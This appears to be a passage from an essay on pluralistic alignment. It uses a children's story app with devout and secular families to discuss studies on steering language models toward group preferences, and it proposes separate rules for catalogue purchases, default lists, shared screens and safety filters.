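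Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, warn against counting any change in a steered system's output as success. If a family asks for traditional stories and the list changes, the new list may still reflect a cliché about tradition. They want researchers to compare results with the stated preferences of the people concerned, and to check that a system does not invent differences where two groups agree. Even results that look right call for caution. In one of the areas *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested, models that differed greatly in how closely they followed an organisation's way of deciding reached similarly accurate decisions. Two systems could likewise recommend the same folk tale, one because it honours elders and the other because it is old, and then recommend different stories next.

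Matching a population has also proved difficult. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, tried to predict how people in 131 countries had answered survey questions. Their method divides a country into groups by age, gender and sometimes education, religion or ethnicity. It has a model write several viewpoints for each group, predicts an answer from each viewpoint and combines the answers. Its predictions were 8 to 26 per cent closer to the real answers than those of an earlier method that used one model per broad community.

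Counting every group equally worked slightly better than weighting groups by size. The models' predictions were less accurate for the larger groups, so giving those groups less weight reduced the overall error. The result therefore has no bearing on how much influence a group deserves, whatever its size.

A system can also be right about a population overall but wrong about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, in which 80 per cent of one and 20 per cent of the other prefer option A. A system that mixed the groups up would still correctly predict that half of all people prefer A. Similarly, an app that sent wizard stories to the devout families and stories about the prophets to the others could annoy almost everyone, even if it recommended each kind of story in the right proportion overall.

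These tests measured what models wrote or decided when asked a question, which is a different task from choosing ten stories from a catalogue. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025), models gave balanced answers to contested questions and could argue either side when told to, but took definite positions when asked to judge. Ranking stories is a kind of judging, so a model that discusses religion even-handedly may still be biased when it draws up a list.

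### A rule for each decision

The four shared decisions differ enough that one rule is unlikely to suit them all, so whoever has the authority to choose should choose a rule for each decision separately.

The guarantee that Revel and colleagues propose makes sense for the catalogue. Families ignore stories they don't want, so the priority is to give each group something it loves. A service could do that first and spend the rest of its budget on whatever is most popular. In the example, it would buy some stories about the prophets even though 70 households will never watch them.

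The default list should also help the app find out what a new family likes. Ten animal stories would be inoffensive, but both groups like them equally, so the family's clicks wouldn't show which group's tastes it shares. A better list might start with animals and include a few stories of every other type further down. The app should ask about prohibitions before it shows those other types, so that a family that forbids stories about magic can say so before being offended by one.

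People sharing a screen all see the same story, so stories that everyone likes are more valuable there than on separate screens. If two children with opposite tastes take turns choosing, each sees a story they rate 1 half the time and a story they rate 0 the other half, for an average of 0.5. If both rate animal stories 0.6, showing those is better for both of them. Taking turns would be better if they rated animal stories below 0.5.

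Safety rules remove content for everyone, so they should normally need support from every large group, as bridging requires. If only some families object to the content, an optional filter does less damage than a ban. But a majority that enjoys jokes about a small minority will not vote to remove them, and filters used by minority families cannot stop other children from learning to laugh at minority children. Protection against that kind of harm has to come from a rule that does not depend on how many people approve of it, such as a human rights standard.
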